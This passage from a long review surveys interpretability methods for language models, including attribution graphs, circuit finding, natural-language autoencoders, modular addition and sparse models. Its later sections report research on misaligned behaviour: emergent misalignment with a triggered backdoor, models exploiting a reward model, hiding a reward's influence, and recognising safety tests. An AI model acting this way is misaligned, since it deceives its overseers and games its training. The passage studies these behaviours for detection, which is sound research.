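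They are much worse at predicting exactly what a change will do. When the researchers made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences then grew considerably from layer to layer. The comparison with a Taylor approximation would lead one to expect this, because changing the activations moves both models away from the one point where they are certain to agree.

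Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own rough judgement, it covers only prompts they chose, and they say openly that the cases they published are the successes. The estimate still seems useful, because a reader who saw only the published graphs would guess a much higher figure.

### What a graph leaves out

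Many of the failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph accurately traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the text just after the letter B, but it did not explain the more interesting step of picking out 1945 as the right answer, which happened in the choice of where to attend. The researchers investigated further by hand and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

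They suggest a way to include attention. How strongly one token attends to another depends on the activations at both tokens, so one can divide that strength among pairs of features, one from each token. Take a story that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The present graph traces the continuation "Sally" only to the earlier "Sally". A graph with pairs could also show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it and is also the current word. However, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and a single behaviour may be spread over several attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. When they published the method, Ameisen's group named attention as one of the most important directions for further work.

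Error terms can also hide the explanation. The researchers asked Haiku to write malware, scrambling the spelling and capitals of the request, and it refused. In the graph, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data contained little text of this kind. This is a serious weakness because people often want an explanation when a prompt is unusual.

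A graph also shows only active features, but a feature's inactivity can matter too. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku made up facts about someone, we need to know why these features were inactive, but an ordinary graph omits them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works if one already has a suspicion to test. Otherwise, there are tens of millions of inactive features to search.

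### Circuits inside the original network

Some of these problems come from using a replacement at all. Training one also takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen's group estimate that a transcoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open model of moderate size, would take roughly 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor used for AI. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) instead look for the part of the original network that accounts for its answer to one prompt. Their nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, and their edges are the connections that carry one node's output into another. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the small open model they mainly studied, has 386,713 of these edges.

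To score the edges, Wu and Barez first write a corrupted version of the prompt that lacks the crucial information. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they keep the answer options but replace the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" An edge matters if the model's answer changes when that edge carries the signal from the corrupted prompt instead of the real one. Testing the edges one by one would take too long, so they estimate all the scores together with integrated gradients, using the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The highest-scoring edges, up to a chosen number, form the circuit. The baseline limits what the circuit can explain. If the model tends to choose option A whatever the question, it will tend to do so on the corrupted prompt too, so the scores will largely miss this tendency.

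To measure how faithful a circuit is, they run it on the original prompt and calculate its *normalized deviation faithfulness*, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min( | L(full) − L(circuit) | / | L(full) − L(corrupted) |, 1 )

Here L is the logit of the correct option minus the average logit of the others. L(full) and L(corrupted) are its values for the whole network on the real and corrupted prompts. Suppose these are 5 and 1, and the circuit alone gives 3.4. The circuit is off by 1.6, which is 0.4 of the difference between 5 and 1, so its NDF is 0.6. A circuit that gave 6.6 would get the same score, since an answer that is too confident also departs from the network's behaviour. The usual measure, (L(circuit) − L(corrupted)) / (L(full) − L(corrupted)), is unbounded. On one marketing question it gave a circuit 2.15, where NDF gives 0.

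At first, the method needed about 200,000 edges, half of the network, to reach an average NDF of 0.6 on MMLU. But Wu and Barez noticed that when a prompt's own scores produced a poor circuit, the scores from a paraphrase sometimes produced a good one. So they had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question, built one circuit from each of the ten versions, ran all ten circuits on the original question and kept the one with the highest NDF. With this change, 5,000 edges were enough to reach 0.6. This result is the basis for their claim that 1.3% of the connections recover about 60% of the model's performance on an MMLU question, but it doesn't mean that the circuits answer 60% of the questions correctly.

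Choosing the best of ten circuits by NDF and then reporting its NDF inflates the score. In a control experiment on the astronomy questions, the best of ten random circuits stayed near an NDF of 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, which suggests that the inflation is limited. The method did less well on a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where circuits of 5,000 edges (0.3% of the total) reached an average NDF of 0.4.

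Another check, removing a circuit and running the rest of the network, provides only weak evidence that the circuit is a good one. When Wu and Barez did this, the NDF fell to between 0.1 and 0.2 on the exam questions, which suggests that the circuit was necessary. But the same happened when they removed the poor circuits that the earlier methods had found.

It is also unclear whether there is only one circuit to find. Wu and Barez compared seven circuits of 500 edges in GPT-2 Small for one sentence of the "Mary and John" type. One circuit came from the task in general, one from the sentence itself and five from variants of the sentence. Only 66 edges appeared in all seven. Wu and Barez take this as a sign of a common core, which is reasonable, but more than four fifths of each circuit depended on the wording that produced it. A small circuit that reproduces an answer shows that its connections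 can produce that answer, but the network may also use others.

A list of heads and layers also doesn't show what they represent. To find that out, Wu and Barez first find the circuit, then apply *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features. They tried this on 32 sentences for which GPT-2 Small was strongly biased toward a stereotyped "he" or "she". Switching off the gender features in each sentence's most faithful circuit reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for those in its least faithful circuit. This is fairly good evidence that NDF measures something useful in practice.

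### Describing an activation in words

Both graphs and circuits take skill to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic whose output is ordinary text. It uses two copies of the language model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the activation at one token and one layer, without the prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. The researchers train the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible. Their measure of success is

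1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

and their autoencoders reach between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward text for being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente's group therefore first trains both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. In some early runs without this step, the text turned to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, so the group also checked the explanations in several other ways.

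To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the meaning of the words. The researchers also tested activations whose contents they could predict, and found that the explanations became more informative during training, although sometimes only a little. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

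The explanations also contain many false statements, and training did not make these rarer. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Statements were right more often when they described the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several nearby tokens. But the researchers could only check statements about the prompt. The error rate is unknown for statements about what the model is doing with the prompt, which is what readers mostly want to know.

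Interventions give some indirect evidence on this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, after a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the explanations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is a better test than one in which they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and got rhymes with "mouse" about half the time, because here the edited text did not name the answer they wanted. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

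They also tested whether the explanations reveal when a model recognizes a safety test. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share of flagged responses rose when they steered the model toward recognizing tests, fell when they steered it away, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. But in a test about blackmail, the explanations mentioned the evaluation less often than the model's own answers did. Fraser-Taliente's group conclude that the rates are useful for comparing conditions but do not measure how strongly a model suspects a test.

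In a further trial, automated investigators examined a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its *reward model*, the system that scores answers during training. Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could identify this as the root cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data, but those with a sparse autoencoder could not reliably do so. The result also depended on the layer. Text from autoencoders trained on a later layer included some of the odd habits but not the reward model behind them.

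A description of an activation does not show how the model computed the activation or what it affected later. The verbalizer is also a large language model that nobody can fully interpret, and it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In one case, the researchers checked its explanations with an attribution graph. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then looked back at its own result. The attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they affected the answer more than the tool's 492 did.

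## Describing what a whole network computes and tends to do

Circuit tracing and related methods start from one prompt. Researchers have mostly had to use very small networks to find out what a network does on every input, and the best-known example only does addition.

### A network that adds around a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on *modular addition*, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The network had one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. At first it only memorized the pairs of numbers it was trained on, which were 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Much later in training, it began to answer the other pairs correctly too.

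Nanda's group worked out from the weights and activations how it did this:

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). It uses five circles, with w = 2πk/113 and k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

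   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)) on every circle and add the results to give the logit.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single circle would not be enough, because some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and this wrong one about 1.4.

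Several tests support this account. The matrix that turns the neurons' activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each circle, with less than 0.6% left over. When Nanda's group replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one circle, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network clearly worse. Keeping only those five reduced its loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%, which suggests that most of what the account leaves out is noise.

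This account is valuable because it explains why the network's answers are right. It isn't needed to predict them, since a computer can list all 12,769. Nanda and colleagues also used it to study training, by measuring how well the five frequencies worked at earlier stages. They found that the circular mechanism had formed gradually while the network was still failing on new pairs, which could not be seen from the answers alone. The sudden improvement came afterward, as the memorized answers faded.

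One part of the network remained unexplained. Nanda's group had described what enters the MLP layer and what leaves it, but not how the layer gets from one to the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a close variant with fixed attention, in which the MLP layer has to double an angle. Each neuron responds to the angle shifted by its own amount φ, and the sum over neurons approximates an integral from −π to π:

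∫ ReLU[ cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) ] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle under the curve, as in the usual method for estimating an area by hand.

These accounts describe particular networks and may not hold for every network that does the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that different training settings led to different circuits for modular addition. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports trigonometric addition in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

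### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

It is hard to say how complete such an account is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using proof length as a measure. Someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every input, and the better they understand it, the shorter the proof can be.

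Researchers trained 151 small networks, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks all worked in much the same way. Each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it, and the network copied whatever it attended to.

A proof in this setting is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a figure that the network's accuracy cannot fall below. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such programs. Four of them show the trade between length and tightness:

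| What the proof uses | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| The separation of attending from copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole account | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole account, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

In the 34-million-operation proof, the program checks only simplified sequences instead of all 16.8 million inputs. The simplified versions of a four-number sequence keep its largest number and its last number and use at most one other. If the network answers all of them correctly, it also answers the original correctly. The 2-million-operation proof also uses the fact that attention hardly depends on the last number, so it can treat all sufficiently small numbers as one group. Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the program has to assume the worst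 case wherever the account leaves something open.

Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The method can therefore be used to grade an explanation, however it was found. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they grade explanations on both accuracy and simplicity.

The proof that runs the network on every input illustrates the difference between explaining outputs and understanding a network. It contains the result for every input and gives the best possible guarantee, but it involves no understanding of the network.

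The main obstacle to shorter proofs was noise. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each a simple pattern plus small errors. In the real network, these errors do not build up much, but nobody could give a short reason why. A proof that simplifies each matrix separately therefore has to assume that they build up. When Gross and colleagues tried such a proof, the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason to find, which would make the problem much worse in networks with many layers.

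These guarantees also concern average accuracy, so a guarantee of 95.3% does not show which inputs might make up the other 4.7%. Yip and colleagues later extended the approach to an MLP layer and derived a useful limit on its error from the weights alone, in time proportional to the number of weights.

### Addition in a large language model

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also add, although this is a tiny part of what it learned. In their work on circuit tracing, Ameisen and colleagues studied prompts such as "calc: 36+59=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such prompts, so it was possible to check them all. For each feature, they drew a 100-by-100 grid showing which sums activated it.

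The shapes on the grids suggest what the features do. A vertical or horizontal band means the feature responds to one of the two numbers, a diagonal band means it responds to sums of a certain size, and a regular lattice of dots means it responds to the last digits. One feature of this last kind is active whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. For 36 + 59, some features represent the approximate size of the sum, while others represent that its last digit is 5, because 6 and 9 add to 15. Together they produce the answer, 95.

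The researchers also used the virtual weights to see how these features connect in general. They considered only features that were active on some of the 10,000 prompts, which excluded many possible interference weights. Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for last digits also work outside arithmetic prompts. For instance, one helps predict the year in a citation from the journal's volume number.

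The account of how Haiku adds is a catalogue of rules of thumb, each covering part of the grid, that usually agree on the right answer. It covers every input of this form, but it describes the mechanism less completely because it has the same gaps as the attribution graphs. Checking all 10,000 inputs did not reveal a single procedure comparable to the five circles, though a tidier description might exist.

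### Splitting a network's weights into readable pieces

Goodfire, a company that does research on the internals of neural networks, has tried to take apart a whole language model without choosing a task first. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, work on the weights themselves, so they don't need a replacement model with a different structure. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

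W ≈ Σ U V ᵀ

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. The pieces and a leftover term add up exactly to the matrix. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that are in superposition.

Countless sums of this kind would reproduce the matrix. Bushnaq's group looks for one in which only a few pieces matter at any given token. A second network learns to estimate how important each piece is at that token, from 0 to 1. Training switches off the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, and penalizes any resulting change in the output.

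The training switches off the unimportant pieces in many combinations and also searches for the combination that damages the output most. Switching them all off together would not be enough, because a lookup table could pass that test. It could have a separate piece for each training text, designed to reproduce the network's output on that text, with all the others labelled unimportant. Switching the others off would leave the output unchanged, even though the pieces explained nothing about the network. Leaving some of them on would reveal the problem, because they would interfere with the piece for that text. The aim is for the pieces used on one text to still work alongside those used on another, so that explanations of single outputs can be combined.

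The decomposed model had 67 million parameters and four layers. Outside the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back, the method found 9,972 pieces in use. About 205 of them, or 2%, matter at a typical token. Many seem to have a recognizable role. For example, two pieces in the second layer are important at nearly every token, and together they make the model attend to the previous token. The connection between them is strong at short distances in several attention heads, so a researcher looking at one head at a time would see only part of this behaviour.

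The decomposed model is a good deal less accurate than the original. With all the pieces on, it predicts text as well as the original did after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it does as well as the original did after about 8% to 12%. Because models learn most of what they learn early in training, the loss rises only from 2.71 to about 3.0. A more serious problem is that a long enough search can still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that wreck the output. The output's divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches is desirable, since even a correct decomposition leaves some noise for the search to exploit. But they don't know how much resistance is needed before accounts of single outputs can be combined into an account of the whole network.

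As a practical test, they edited one piece by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, even though they had chosen a task that suited their method. They also acknowledge that they have not yet explained how the pieces interact in the nonlinear parts of the network, so their result is closer to a list of parts than to a description of the algorithm.

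### Training a network to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained new networks that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the network is less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

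They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Performance on a task was severely impaired when they removed its circuit and kept the rest of the network.

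The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the type of closing mark. Neither Ge and colleagues nor Wu and Barez could have given such a complete account of a circuit in an ordinary model, where even a simple answer involves hundreds or thousands of connections.

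Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. They chose the tasks these circuits perform because they looked simple. They also checked whether the parts of the string circuit kept the same meaning across all the training text, and only some did. So even here, they have fully explained a few tasks, not a whole network.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined how much of a weight-sparse transformer one can explain without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a large body of text where this changed the predictions most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. If setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it under the rule reduces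 that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply also recovers much of the effect, the rule has missed places where the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to at most half of the text, if restoring the weight only where it applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and if restoring the weight only elsewhere recovered no more than 25%.

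Rules describing when a weight matters were reliable on new text for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in Gao's coding model and for 9.6% in another sparse model trained on short stories. In two ordinary models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no such rule. A rule can also explain that a weight matters near words such as "called" and "shouted" without explaining what the weight contributes.

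Gao's group call their readable models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To get around these limits, they have tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two, so that people can study the sparse model instead. The results are preliminary, and researchers would again have to ask how faithful the replacement is to the original.

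### Tendencies with a known internal cause

People who rely on a language model may care more about its tendencies, such as flattery or deception, than about how it closes quotation marks. Researchers have traced a few such tendencies to internal causes without working out the whole mechanism.

The clearest example comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests. The training answers contained insecure code and did not mention the security flaws. The fine-tuned model unexpectedly behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and saying that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples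 asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone cannot have caused the change.

Betley's group also trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. This model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and hardly any when it was absent. A summary of its behaviour on prompts without the trigger would have missed this tendency, however many prompts it covered.

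Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for the cause. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare a model's features before and after fine-tuning of this kind. Several features had become more active. The one that stood out responds most strongly, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations made such answers less common. When only a small share of the training data was bad, the feature could become more active before tests of the model's behaviour found anything wrong.

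Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, published by Anthropic, start from a description of the tendency. For a trait such as sycophancy, meaning telling people what they want to hear, a language model writes some instructions that encourage it and others that discourage it. The researchers then calculate

v = (average activation when the trait appears) − (average activation when it does not)

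They did this for sycophancy, malice and making up facts, in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Moving the activations along v strengthened the trait, and moving them the other way weakened it. They also fine-tuned the models on various datasets and measured how far each one had shifted along v. The correlation between this shift and how strongly the model then showed the trait was between 0.76 and 0.97.

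Such interventions are good evidence that a feature or direction helps cause a tendency, but they show much less about how it does so or what activates it in a particular conversation. The methods also need a starting point. Chen's group had to name the trait, and Wang's group had a model from before the change to compare with. Auditing exercises test whether people can find a tendency without such help.

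### Whether a compact description exists

Understanding a large network as a whole may be impossible, and all of these results fall well short of it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network and train it to recognize objects, but the trained network's knowledge of those objects is spread over millions of weights. They argue that the code may be easy to understand while the trained network has no description short enough for a person to grasp. They were mainly interested in the brain, which they thought neuroscientists might understand better by studying how it learns.

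The modular addition network shows that a trained network can have a compact description when its task is itself a compact rule. A complete description of a network that can name the capital of every country would have to list all the capitals. Haiku's rules for addition suggest that a large model may not learn a compact procedure even when one exists.

Kästner and Crook's argument that patterns recur in large networks is a better reply. A description far too long to remember could still be usable, as a dictionary is, if people could look up the part they needed. Goodfire's result gives this some support, since about 2% of the pieces matter at a typical token. But to be sure of an answer, people would also need some reason to think that nothing in the rest of the network would change it, and Gross's group could not show this with little computation, even for leftover noise in a one-layer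 network.

Someone can know how a network was trained without knowing what it learned. Betley and colleagues had every fine-tuning example, and the result still surprised them.

Lillicrap and Kording are probably right about complete descriptions of large networks, but their objection has less force against narrower general claims. For example, "This feature makes the model more malicious" is a short statement that holds across many prompts, and researchers could test it without a full description of the model.

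### From a general account back to one output

Carrillo and colleagues thought that anyone who can interpret a whole model can easily explain one of its predictions. The networks in this section can be used to test that claim.

For modular addition, the formula that describes the whole network mostly explains single outputs too. Putting 100 and 20 into the formula gives 7 the highest total, which explains why the network answers 7 to 100 + 20. But the formula always picks the right answer, so if the network got a pair of numbers wrong, the cause would have to be something the formula leaves out.

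An account of the actual mechanism can also explain errors. In the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, the copying is reliable only for numbers above about 6. Errors are therefore more likely when all four numbers are very small, as they are in about 0.01% of sequences.

One of Gao's circuits decides whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, it predicts two closing brackets. But the same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens and 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues used this account of the circuit to predict that the model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

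A catalogue of parts is less helpful, because one must still find which parts produced the output. Goodfire's model continues "The princess lost" with "her", at a probability of 0.586. To explain this, Bushnaq and colleagues had to trace how the model processed that prompt. They kept only what was needed to produce the word, which left a graph of six pieces carrying the information that a princess is female and that a possessive might follow "lost". These six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the researchers switched off the other pieces in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph that did better on this test had 150 pieces, and they did not try to interpret all of them.

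Knowing a disposition explains the least about any one output. The toxic persona feature helps explain why Betley's model gives malicious answers much more often than the original model. But the model had the same disposition when it gave acceptable answers, which it did about four times out of five on the selected questions. To learn why it gave one user a malicious answer, someone would still have to trace that answer.

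## Adding up explanations of many outputs

Carrillo and colleagues describe the approach of aggregating local explanations. Researchers have tried to do this by selecting, averaging and grouping explanations, and by turning them into rules. These methods combine explanations that refer to the input; merging circuits from different prompts is a separate problem.

### Choosing which explanations to read

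Few people will read more than a handful of explanations carefully, so the choice of examples matters. Along with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues published a way of choosing them called *submodular pick*. It begins by explaining every input in a dataset. For text, each word j then gets an overall importance

I(j) = √( Σ |W(i, j)| ), summed over all inputs i

where W(i, j) is the weight of word j in the explanation of input i. The value of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them, so a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. The procedure picks the most valuable explanation, then the one that adds most to it, and continues until it reaches the number the person is willing to read. The result always has at least 63% of the best possible value.

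This procedure leaves out rare behaviour first. In the paper's small example of five documents and five words, the two explanations it picks include every word except one that matters in few documents.

Ribeiro's group tested the method on the classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". They trained a second version with many of these words removed. The original did better on posts held back from training (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on a new collection of web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People without expertise in machine learning then compared explanations of the two classifiers for six documents and said which classifier would work better in the real world. They did well even when the documents were chosen at random, and much better when the method picked them.

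This fault was common enough to find easily. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, so six random posts have a 77% chance of including at least one that contains it. For a fault that affects one post in 1,000, the chance is 0.6%.

### Averaging scores

Another approach is to add up the scores for each word or input variable. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that this favours frequent words. Individual scores are noisy, so a word like "the" can get a high total even if it is irrelevant to the model.

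With SHAP, people usually average the absolute scores, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. The loan network shows why. These are its SHAP scores for each kind of applicant, with all applicants as the background:

| Applicants | Share | Decision | Income score | Debt-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income, low debt ratio | 35% | Approve | +0.225 | +0.425 |
| Higher income, high debt ratio | 35% | Refuse | +0.075 | −0.425 |
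| Low income, low debt ratio | 15% | Refuse | −0.525 | +0.175 |
| Low income, high debt ratio | 15% | Refuse | −0.175 | −0.175 |

Each variable's signed scores average exactly zero, although the network uses both variables. The absolute scores average 0.21 for income and 0.35 for the debt ratio. These averages give a reasonable ranking, but they don't show which way either variable pushes the decision, or that income has the largest single score in the table and determines the decision for three applicants in ten.

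Plotting every score keeps much of the information that averaging loses. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable AI for Trees* using TreeExplainer, which calculates exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees. One of their models used 79 variables to predict the risk of death for 14,407 people. Several medical measurements had low average importance but a very large effect on the predictions for a few people, always raising the predicted risk. The plots also showed that a blood pressure of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

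They applied the same idea to a model's errors. For a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, they divided the error among the input variables and followed each variable's share over time. As a test, they swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap had no visible effect on the overall error, but it clearly changed the share for one of the rooms. The method also uncovered a real fault in the hospital's records that nobody had noticed.

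TreeExplainer's shortcut works only for trees. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that general-purpose methods, which also work on neural networks, would have needed almost two days of processor time to compute the ordinary scores on their kidney-disease data, and over three years to compute scores for pairs of variables.

Even exact scores for every data point can miss a variable that the model uses. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with a function of two variables and a dataset whose points form a ring. The first variable's SHAP score is zero at every point on the ring, although the output there depends on it. SHAP fills in variables at random, so it runs the function on combinations that never occur in the data, and the outputs for those combinations can cancel the variable's effect on real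 data points.

To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the scores, so that the average also covers the new combinations. They prove that one can then safely discard a variable whose average is zero, and that discarding one with a small average has a limited effect. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP, even when it approximates the true Shapley values badly. But the average now includes applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment, so it is a worse description of how the network treats real people.

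### Grouping explanations

An average is also a poor description of a model that does one task in several ways. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, therefore sorted explanations into groups:

1. Make a heatmap for each image, showing how much each pixel contributed to the output.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
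3. Group similar heatmaps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Find the groups that stand apart most clearly and show them to a person.

The heatmaps come from passing the output score back through the model, layer by layer. Each unit divides its score among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit has a score of 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 0.4 and 0.2.

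The method found four groups among one classifier's heatmaps of horse photographs. In one group, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it relied on a source tag, a line of text in the corner. One of these groups contained upright images and the other wide ones. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

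This classifier was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. A neural network trained on the same images relied on the horse and rider, but clustering revealed a different fault in it. The researchers had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and the network was using the padding to recognize aeroplanes, whose photographs usually have plain blue sky at the edges. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of image by hand. The padding is therefore better evidence of clustering's value than the source tag, which they could already see in individual heatmaps.

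Such shortcuts are still common. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (2026) reviews examples from medical imaging, language models and several other fields.

Clustering heatmaps separates strategies by which parts of the image influenced the output, so two mechanisms that respond to the same part can end up in one group. A strategy that affects only a few images may not form a group. A person must also guess what the heatmaps in a group have in common. Pasting the tag onto the Ferrari was valuable because it tested such a guess.

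Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, reduce a large collection of local explanations to a few that can stand in for the rest. Each explanation is a simple model, such as a linear formula, that can also make predictions for other inputs. One version of their method looks for the set S with the greatest *coverage*:

C(S) = share of data points on which at least one model in S comes within ε of the original's output

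For many problems, five explanations out of hundreds were enough to imitate the original model closely, which suggests that many local explanations are redundant. However, the coverage formula counts a point as covered if any model in the set fits it. Two models, one that approves everybody and one that refuses everybody, would together cover every loan decision without explaining any of them. Using such a set on a new applicant also requires knowing which explanation applies.

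### Testing general claims

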